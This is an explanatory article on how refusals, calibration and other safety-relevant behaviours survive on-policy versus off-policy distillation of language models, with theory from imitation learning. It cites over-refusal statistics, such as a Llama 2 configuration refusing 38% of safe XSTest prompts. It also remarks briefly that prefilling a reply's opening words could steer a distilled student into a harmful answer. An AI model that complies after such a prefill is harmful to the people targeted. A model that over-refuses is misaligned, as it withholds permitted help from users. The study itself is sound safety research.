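# Which behaviours survive distillation when students train on their own outputs

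## Distillation on the teacher's outputs and on the student's own

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to transfer the abilities of a large language model to a smaller, cheaper one, though the teacher can also be the same model with extra information in its prompt. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text it did not write, usually the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token. Comparisons of the two have mostly measured skills such as mathematics. But language models also have behaviours that matter for safety, such as whether they refuse a request, whether they admit ignorance or make up an answer, and, in some models, quirks that nobody intended. It is not obvious that these behaviours pass to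 a student, or persist in one, in the same way as skills.

### Soft targets and teacher-written text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software running the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats. The model produces both correct proofs and polite refusals this way, so copying its behaviour amounts to copying its next-token distributions.

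Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a network has learned sits in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier looking at a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student that trains only on the correct label never sees that ratio. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole distribution, which they called soft targets. When the teacher is nearly certain, the small probabilities hardly affect the training loss, so they flattened the distribution with a temperature $T$:

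$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary output, and raising $T$ shifts probability toward the unlikely classes.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, while a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it gave to each possible digit. In another experiment, the images used for distillation included no 3s. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but it read 98.6% of them correctly after one number was adjusted to correct its bias against answering "3". It had learned to recognise a digit missing from its training images by matching the teacher's probabilities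 on images of other digits.

For text, the same loss applies at every position of a response. If $c$ is the prefix, $q$ the teacher's distribution and $\pi$ the student's, the student minimises

$$-\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

summed over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied this to machine translation under the name of word-level distillation and then proposed a cruder alternative. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept one high-probability translation of each, and trained the student to predict the tokens of those translations. The teacher's probabilities drop out of the procedure entirely. On paper this looks like a poor approximation, since in their German–English data a single output carried on average about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. In practice their best student ran ten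 times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

Their last step is what developers now call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the tokens of given responses without using teacher probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that SFT needs only the teacher's text, so it also works when the teacher's distributions are unavailable.

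### Who writes the prefix

In both of these methods the student practises on prefixes that somebody else wrote, whereas in use it has to continue from its own. The name for this mismatch is exposure bias, and imitation learning theory puts bounds on how fast the resulting errors can pile up. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, dealt with it by having the student generate the training text. Given a prompt $x$, the student samples a complete response $y$, called a rollout, and the loss compares the two models along it:

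$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The update treats the rollout as fixed text and changes only the student's predictions at each token. Agarwal and colleagues also included a parameter that sets the share of training text that comes from the student, from 0 (a fixed dataset) to 1 (fully on-policy).

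The share of training text the student writes, the divergence, and the learning rate (the size of each update) are separate settings, but experimenters often change them together. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired student-written text with reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. It paired teacher-written text with forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. A difference between the two students could therefore come from either the text or the divergence.

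Song and Zheng distinguish "off-policy", which describes where the prefixes come from, from "offline", which describes learning from a fixed collection. Suppose a developer samples ten thousand rollouts from the student on Monday and trains on them all week. The rollouts are on-policy on Monday, but by Wednesday the student's weights have changed and the rollouts come from an older version of the model. Rescoring them with the teacher does not fix this, because the prefixes are still ones that the current student might never reach. Off-policy training also does not have to be offline, because a teacher can generate new answers throughout the run, and none of them will come from the student.

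| Method | Who writes the response | What the student matches at each position |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | People, or another outside source | The next token of the response |
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | The next token of the response |
| Soft targets on fixed text | The teacher or an outside source | The teacher's next-token distribution |
| On-policy distillation | The current student | The teacher's distribution, or its probability for the token the student chose |

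### An arithmetic problem and a harmful request

In off-policy distillation on the problem 5 + 2 × 3, the teacher writes something like "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11", and training raises the student's probability for each of those tokens. If the student adds before it multiplies, the text it trains on doesn't contain that mistake.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token, including those where the student goes wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a student wrongly answering "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21." Kellogg (2025) transcribed the figure with its percentages. The teacher gives 80% to the plus sign but only 5% to the "2" that follows, and 15% to the "is" that commits the student to adding first. Its probabilities then rise, and the final "21" gets 99% because it follows from the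 earlier steps. The score for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student had given that "2" a probability of 50%, the penalty there would be about 2.3, while the penalty on the wrong final answer could not exceed about 0.01. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole response wrong without locating the error.

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. In off-policy distillation from a teacher that refuses, the student trains on the refusal and learns to begin one after that prompt. It gets no training on how to continue after "Sure, here is a draft", which is how its reply would start if it failed to refuse. If the dataset contains only mathematics, the student gets no training in refusal at all.

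In on-policy distillation, the student may well write "Sure, here is a draft", and the teacher then supplies a probability distribution at each of those tokens. It will probably give "Sure" a low probability. But the arithmetic example suggests that once the student has written half a phishing email, the other half may be as predictable to the teacher as "21" was. Whether the teacher still favours refusal at that point depends on the teacher. Shang and colleagues used one whose developers had added refusals and safe rewrites to its pretraining text. They found that, at positions where the original student produced harmful words, on-policy distillation cut the probability of those words far more than off-policy distillation did. However, they plotted only five words, chosen because the on-policy student and the safety-trained comparison model both suppressed them strongly, so the gap overstates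 the method's advantage. *PolicyAlign* (2026) runs the same loop with a teacher that is guided by a written safety policy in its prompt.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving 5 + 2 × 3, while a disposition is something it tends to do, such as declining to write a phishing email that it may be able to write. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such systematic tendencies propensities. They distinguish the two formally: more capability never hurts on a task, but a propensity has an ideal range, and a model can fail by being above or below it. In their example, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious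 one takes the certain 10 dollars, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Refusal also has an ideal range, because a model can be useless if it refuses too much and dangerous if it refuses too little.

Safe behaviour can depend partly on capability. A small student, for example, may comply with a harmful request because it lacks the capability to recognise the harm. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure would use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety.

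A model's benchmark score can therefore stay almost the same while its dispositions change. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If these had been a single model before and after distillation, a report of its accuracy would have shown only a two-point change. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of distilled students generally measure only task performance and don't check whether the students also acquired the teacher's safety characteristics.

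### Transfer, retention and persistence

To say that a behaviour "survives distillation" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own comparison.

*Transfer* means that the teacher's behaviour appears in the student. Testing for it requires the teacher's score and the student's scores before and after training, because a student that already refused phishing requests before training did not learn to refuse them from the teacher.

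*Retention* means that the student keeps a behaviour it had before the training step, and losing that behaviour is called forgetting. Thinking Machines had this problem when it trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents. It needed separate tests for whether the model knew the documents and whether it still followed instructions. Retention and transfer can conflict, because a student that faithfully copies a compliant teacher loses its own refusals.

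*Persistence* means that the behaviour survives later training, perhaps by a customer. Shang and colleagues measure it as the rise in harmful compliance after one pass of further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. One of their comparison models, which had conventional safety training and no distillation, complied with 2.58% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning and 14.16% after it, though nothing in the mathematics data concerned harm. A good safety score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of persistence.

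### How researchers measure each behaviour

Skills are usually measured by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, which can be checked against an answer key. Refusals are harder to score because someone or something has to judge what counts as compliance. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same set of responses from two Llama models under attack. One classifier gave rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the ranking, while a human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The cutoff also mattered. The same 1-to-5 harm ratings gave a rate of 4.6% when a 3 counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

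Differences of a few points between studies with different judges are therefore close to meaningless. Large gaps under a single judge are more reliable, and all eight evaluators agreed on which of two attacks was much stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) add in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the two rates must estimate the same thing. They liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

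A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing indiscriminately, so careful studies report over-refusal as well. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines this as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible, as with a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. A common test is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. One configuration of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on a fixed refusal message refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

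Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Because neither measure catches every problem, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, added a ranking measure, the chance that a correct answer has strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. When they applied on-policy self-distillation to Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6% and expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.321, but the ranking measure fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's average confidence after training was 0.996, so its confidence no longer helped users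 much in telling right answers from wrong ones.

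## How imitation errors build up over a long output

A student can agree with its teacher at almost every token and still write a poor response, because each token it writes becomes part of the prefix for the next one. By 2010, researchers in imitation learning, the study of programs that learn to act by copying an expert, had worked out how much damage this can do. They tested their ideas on racing games and Super Mario. Their results also apply to text, where the expert is the teacher, the learner is the student, a state is a prefix, and an action is the choice of the next token.

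### The worst case for plain copying

Let $T$ now be the number of tokens in a response. Suppose the teacher always picks the same token after a given prefix. A student trained on teacher-written text picks a different token with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the prefixes in that text, and each bad token adds a penalty of at most 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total extra penalty can grow with the square of $T$.

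The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the student has written exactly what the teacher would have written, so its prefixes look like the ones it trained on. If $\varepsilon_t$ is its error rate at token $t$ on teacher-written prefixes, the chance that its first mistake comes at token $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the student may face prefixes unlike any in its training data, where nothing limits its error rate. The worst case therefore charges the full cost of 1 for token $t$ and for every token after it:

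$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

In the worst case, imitation errors grow with the square of the output's length. A student that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time has an error rate of 0.001, so it could get 500² × 0.001 = 250 tokens wrong in a 500-token response, which is half of its output.

Imitation errors do the most damage when they come at the start of a response and the student never recovers. A student that gets the first token of a 500-token response wrong half the time, and makes no other errors on teacher-written prefixes, has an average error rate of 0.5/500, or 0.001. If it never recovers from a bad first token, it gets all 500 tokens wrong half the time, which averages 250 wrong tokens per response. If the same error rate were spread evenly over the response, still with no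 recovery, the average would be about 107.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the effect in two video games. In a kart-racing game, they trained a simple steering program on a human's laps, and adding more laps did not stop it falling off the track. The laps were very similar, so the program learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a learner that ended up pressed against one had no example to follow and often stayed there.

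### DAgger

Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first learner on the recording.
2. Run the current learner and note every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data from earlier rounds, and train a new learner on the whole collection.
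5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the learner that does best on validation.

By the fifteenth round, DAgger had produced a kart driver that never fell off the track. The experiment closest to text was handwriting recognition, where the program used its guess at one letter to help it guess the next. When it trained with the previous letter always correct, it read 83.6% of characters correctly, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was modest, but only a small part of the program's input depended on its own earlier guesses.

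To see why DAgger can have a better bound, imagine that the student writes the first $t$ tokens of a response and the teacher writes the rest. At $t = 0$ the teacher writes everything, and at $t = T$ the student does. Each increase in $t$ hands the student one more token, which changes the cost only if the student picks a different token from the teacher. Let $u$ be the most that one such mistake can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the $T$ steps gives

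$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

With 500 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on expected damage is $0.5u$. If the teacher can repair a mistake in one token, $u$ is 1 and the bound is half a token, compared with 250 tokens for plain copying. If a repair takes 20 tokens, the bound is 10. If the teacher cannot repair mistakes at all, $u$ can be as large as 500, which gives the same bound as plain copying.

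The two bounds use different error rates. In the first, $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate on prefixes the teacher wrote. In the second, it is the student's error rate on its own prefixes, which may be much harder to keep low. Setting both to 0.001 assumes that training has made the second rate as low as the first.

The better bound therefore needs a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes and a student that can learn the teacher's corrections. Song and Zheng apply both conditions to language models, where neither is certain to hold. Suppose a student chooses the wrong formula in the second line of a solution. Then $u$ is small if the teacher goes back and corrects the error, and large if it keeps calculating with the wrong formula. Even if the teacher goes back, a small student may be unable to learn when to do the same.

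Language-model teachers seem to recover only partly from a student's errors. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems by itself, and its 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 73.8%. When the teacher continued solutions that the student had begun, it solved fewer problems the longer the student's part was. Some decline was unavoidable, since a teacher that takes over at the last token can't change the student's answer. But a teacher that recovered fully would keep its own score until quite late in the solution.

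Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem reversed exposure bias. Their finding that teachers gave the student's tokens lower probability than the student did is weak evidence, because the student drew those tokens from its own distribution and any different model would give them lower probability on average. The results of their remedy are stronger evidence. When the student strayed, they stopped it, went back to the last sound step and had the teacher continue from there. Training on the resulting data improved reasoning scores by roughly 3%.

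### Where on-policy distillation departs from DAgger

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation consults the teacher on prefixes that the student wrote. But DAgger records one action for each state, while on-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Probabilities suit text, because a prefix often has several good continuations and a disagreement with the teacher need not be a mistake. For the same reason, the $\varepsilon$ in the bounds above, which is a rate of wrong choices, has no exact counterpart in a language model.

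On-policy distillation also keeps no growing dataset. It usually updates the student on its latest rollouts and then discards them. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), DAgger's guarantee holds for any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Gradient descent on each new batch can qualify, so the guarantee does not require a growing dataset. But Ross and colleagues assumed a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point that training can reliably find, and the losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex. DAgger's bound can therefore suggest what may help language models, but it does not guarantee results for them.

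A student can get better at handling its earlier mistakes after its old rollouts are discarded, although discarding them could in principle let it forget. In *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), 99.15% of a sample of prefixes from the original student had become less likely after 40 updates on fresh rollouts, so the student would rarely have practised on them again. Its divergence from the teacher on those prefixes still fell from 0.774 to 0.448, though a good deal of disagreement remained. Fresh rollouts may not even be essential, since *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that fixed rollouts from the initial student gave better results for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs.

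### The dispute over exposure bias

Scheduled sampling, proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2015, was an early remedy for exposure bias in language models. During training on a reference text, it replaces some of the earlier tokens with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. But the training target is still the next token of the reference text. If the reference is "She lives in New York" and the model's prediction replaces "New" with "Paris", the model still trains to write "York" after "She lives in Paris". DAgger avoids this by asking the expert for a new target after every change.

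Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as a quantity that researchers can measure. It is the student's average divergence from the teacher on student-written prefixes, minus the same average on teacher-written ones:

$$\mathrm{EB}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_\pi}\big[D(q \,\|\, \pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_q}\big[D(q \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

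Here $q$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student, and $d_q$ and $d_\pi$ are the distributions of prefixes $c$ that each produces. Using this measure means assuming that the teacher is a good guide on student-written prefixes, but the results on recovery give some reason to doubt that.

In one study, a 3-billion-parameter student distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored better on benchmarks when its training mixed soft targets with hard labels, which are single tokens sampled from the teacher. Yet the student matched the teacher less closely on teacher-written text. The researchers attributed the better scores to lower exposure bias. Their refined versions of the mixture also beat on-policy methods on reasoning and coding, with about a tenth of the training compute. Developers can therefore reduce exposure bias without training on any student-written text.

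Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) argues that the harm had been overestimated. Its tests covered the quality, diversity and consistency of generated text, and included human ratings. Models did somewhat worse when continuing from their own output, but the gap did not widen as the prefix grew longer. They often returned to normal text after a distorted prefix.

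If that holds in general, it removes the cause of the quadratic growth in errors. The worst case assumes that a student never recovers from its first mistake. A student that recovers within $k$ tokens would go wrong on only about $k\varepsilon T$ tokens in total, even if it had trained only on teacher-written text. With $T = 500$ tokens, an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, that is 5 tokens.

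*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different measure, which divides the error accumulated up to a given length by the average error per token. This ratio would grow in proportion to length if mistakes did not make later ones more likely, but it grew faster. Models with less exposure bias also wrote more coherent and less repetitive text. Perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts a given text, did not reflect the accumulation, as expected, since it uses only prefixes from that text.

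Both results can be true, because small departures from the training distribution may accumulate while a reader notices only a modest, steady loss of quality. Both studies predate the long chains of reasoning that students now learn from their teachers, in which one wrong step can ruin the final answer even if every later sentence is fluent. The self-recovery found in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that a student can recover from an error in mathematics.

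### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened the theoretical case against plain copying, which imitation learning researchers call behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell took an error rate per step as given and asked how large the total cost could become. Foster and colleagues asked instead how many demonstrations a student needs. For a student that trains with the usual log loss, as in SFT, and a teacher that always makes the same choice, they proved that

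$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of teacher responses in the training data, $R$ is the largest total reward that a response can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the student could learn. For an answer marked right or wrong, $R$ is 1. The length of the response does not appear.

The log loss sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response, which gives the log-probability of the whole response. Training therefore fits complete responses, which let Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in one. If that chance is 2%, at most 2% of the student's answers can be worse as a result, however badly it behaves after departing. The chance need not rise with length, because the same weights choose every token and a longer response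 provides more examples for training them.

This is consistent with the older result. A student with an error rate of 0.001 per token could still waste 250 tokens out of 500. But under the conditions of the proof, more demonstrations lower that error rate fast enough to offset the extra loss from longer outputs. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under those conditions, no algorithm that consults the teacher on student-written prefixes does better in general. If the teacher samples its tokens, as language models usually do, the loss shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, but it still doesn't grow with length when the total reward is fixed.

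The main condition is that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. Another is that one set of weights serves every position, as in the transformers behind current language models. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learners did no worse as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps, which is consistent with the theory. But the experiment most like ordinary language generation, in which small language models learned to close brackets in the right order, showed the clearest dependence on length, with worse results on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder to represent as length grows, and they support that explanation with an indirect measure of complexity based on the expert's weights.

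They also found cases where consulting the teacher helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the teacher's first move is random and very hard to imitate, but the second move can easily make up for a poor first one. A student that learns only from demonstrations has to imitate both moves, while one that can consult the teacher after its own first move can ignore the teacher's first move and learn the correction.

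### Small students and noisy teachers

Developers often distil a large model into a small one that cannot represent it exactly, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even when the student could come close to the teacher, ordinary next-token training may instead produce a student whose distance from the teacher grows in proportion to the length of the response.

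Training on student-written prefixes does not automatically stop errors from building up. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same problem in the worst case, including the objectives of online imitation algorithms such as DAgger. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they analysed is impractical to compute. That a student is too small to match its teacher is therefore a weaker argument for on-policy distillation than it first appears.

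Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, make a stronger argument based on the teacher's mistakes. They assume that at each token the teacher follows an ideal policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks from a noise distribution, and that the student should match the ideal policy. In a teacher-written response, an early mistake changes everything after it. At 1% noise, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token responses would be free of mistakes.

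The number of teacher-written responses that a student needs can grow exponentially with length. The bound on this number contains the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate and $T$ is the length in tokens. For 500 tokens, the factor is about 1.7 at 0.1% noise, about 155 at 1%, and more than a hundred billion at 5%. When the student writes the prefix, a teacher error affects only one token's label, because the next prefix does not contain the error. The number needed then grows only polynomially with length.

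The experiments support a modified form of on-policy distillation more than the standard one. Sriraman and colleagues had the student always write its most probable token instead of sampling at random, as the standard method does. In one test, they trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, using a teacher with 20% noise. The modified methods reached perfect accuracy, while models trained with SFT or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing. But this teacher was designed to produce only random tokens after the first error in a response, so one randomly sampled mistake by the student made the rest of the teacher's guidance useless.

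In a second test, on school mathematics, all the on-policy methods beat SFT when the teacher worked normally. The noisy version of that teacher got 0% of the problems right, and the student learned with only one of the modified methods. Ordinary teachers are far more reliable than that. Most of the proofs also assume that the student's trainer knows the exact form of the noise, so the theory explains why on-policy training could help, but not how much of its success comes from this source.

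### A prediction about early and late refusals

None of this work studied refusals, but it has implications for them. In the phishing email example, the student chooses its first token with only the prompt as its prefix, and the prompt is the same whether the teacher or the student writes the response. So even a student that begins with "Sure" half the time makes that mistake at a prefix that every teacher-written refusal trains it on.

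Student-written and teacher-written prefixes stay similar for the first few tokens. If the student's error rate is 0.001 per token, the chance that it has diverged from the teacher after five tokens is at most 0.5%. So if the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, training on student-written prefixes should add little to training on the teacher's refusals. This fits Wang and Kacuila's argument that hard labels work best where the next token must be exact, rather than where several tokens would do. The opening of a refusal seems to require exact tokens, although they tested only reasoning, coding and open-ended text.

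The gain from student-written prefixes should instead be large once the student has written "Sure, here is a draft", because the teacher's refusals never contain that prefix. Like Mario pressed against the obstacle, the student is then in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover.

That gain depends on the same two conditions as DAgger's bound. The teacher must switch to refusing after a harmful start, and the student must be able to learn that correction. The student also has to make harmful starts during training, and it makes fewer as it learns to refuse at the outset. If it complies at first in 5% of 10,000 rollouts, it practises stopping 500 times, but if it complies in only 0.1%, it practises 10 times. A user who can write the opening words of the student's reply could therefore still start it on a harmful answer, a situation it has rarely met in training.

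In work on mathematics, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the training signal is often concentrated near the start of the student's output. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, they applied the loss only to the opening part of each response and matched full on-policy distillation with between 2 and 47 times less computation. The opening part of a long solution can run to hundreds of tokens, far more than a model needs to refuse, so much of what counts as early in a solution would be late in a refusal. The result therefore does not show that student-written text also matters most at the start of refusals.

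The prediction is about which prefixes the training data contain, and the student does not have to write them. Sriraman and colleagues mention an earlier robotics method, DART, that adds noise to an expert's actions so that the demonstrations include recoveries. *Backtracking When It Strays* describes training text that keeps the student's faulty steps and follows them with a correction the teacher wrote from a sound prefix. A developer could also place a refusal after a harmful opening and train on the result off-policy. If that worked as well as on-policy distillation, the benefit would come from covering harmful starts. The prediction would be wrong if on-policy distillation greatly increased refusals at the first token, with the divergence and learning rate held fixed.

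## How on-policy distillation corrects each token

In on-policy distillation, the divergence determines how strongly training corrects each token and which tokens gain probability. Two students with the same teacher and rollouts can therefore learn different things if they are trained with different divergences. The difference is largest for behaviour the student rarely shows, such as refusal in a model that nearly always complies.

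### The loop and its settings

In each round, the student samples responses to a batch of prompts, the teacher scores them, and the training program computes the loss and updates the student's weights. The updated student then generates new responses for the next round. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so it can process a whole response in one pass.

Agarwal and colleagues called their general version of this loop Generalized Knowledge Distillation, or GKD. With $\lambda$ for the share of training text that the student writes, and $\bar D(x,y)$ for the average divergence along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the objective is

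$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big]$$

With $q$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the student, the two main choices of divergence at a given prefix are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a compromise, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with a blend of the two. With $m = \beta q + (1-\beta)\pi$, it is

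$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)$$

The gradients of the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence behave like those of forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like those of reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. In the main comparison in "On-Policy Distillation of Language Models", the on-policy students used forward KL for summarisation and arithmetic, and the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence with $\beta = 0.1$ for translation. So training on student-written text does not require reverse KL.

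The loop needs a student that can already write passable responses, because the teacher's scores on gibberish are of little use. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that had been through supervised fine-tuning.

### Credit for later tokens

GKD takes each prefix as given and changes only the choice of the next token. But an early token also affects which prefixes come later. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, took this into account by minimising the reverse KL between whole responses:

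$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reason for choosing reverse KL is that a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL pushes the student to cover all the teacher's alternatives, so the student can end up giving probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's main alternatives.

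The value of this objective equals the sum of the reverse KLs at each position, averaged over the student's responses. Its gradient differs from GKD's, however:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (R_t - 1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right], \qquad R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\log\frac{q(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}{\pi(y_{t'}\mid x,y_{<t'})}$$

$R_t$ sums the teacher's scores for token $t$ and every token after it. Suppose the student writes "Sure" and then a phishing email. GKD corrects "Sure" only for the difference between the teacher and student at that position. MiniLLM also penalizes "Sure" for the email that follows if the teacher assigns low probability to the email's sentences.

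$R_t$ varies a lot from one rollout to the next, and it favours short responses so strongly that students learned to return empty ones. Some small students also produced repetitive phrases that the teacher scored highly. To address these problems, Gu and colleagues computed the immediate term exactly over the vocabulary, blended 20% of the teacher's distribution into the sampling, and divided the later scores by the number of tokens remaining.

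Thinking Machines ignores later tokens when correcting each token, because it found that including them did not improve performance. Song and Zheng describe a constructed case in which an early decision therefore gets no correction, because its effect shows up only in later disagreements.

### Scoring only the token the student wrote

Thinking Machines also saves computation by scoring only the token that the student actually wrote. At position $t$, with prefix $c_t$, the signal is the score from the arithmetic example:

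$$A_t = \log\frac{q(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

and the update moves the weights along $A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid c_t)$. If the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does, $A_t$ is positive and the token becomes more likely. Otherwise it becomes less likely. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) includes a short proof that, averaged over the tokens the student might draw, this update equals the reverse-KL update at that prefix. The program must treat $A_t$ as a fixed number, though. If it differentiated the log ratio itself, the updates would average to zero whatever the teacher's probabilities were.

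Developers usually pair student-written text with reverse KL, partly because tokens sampled from the student can be used to estimate it directly. Tokens sampled from the teacher can be used to estimate forward KL in the same way. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a developer who has the full token distributions of both models can use either divergence on either kind of text.

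### One refusal decision

In the phishing example, suppose the student is about to write its first token. To keep the sums short, let the vocabulary contain only "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here". Piskorz and colleagues give the gradients of the two divergences with respect to each token's logit $z_a$, the raw score behind its probability:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - q(a)$$

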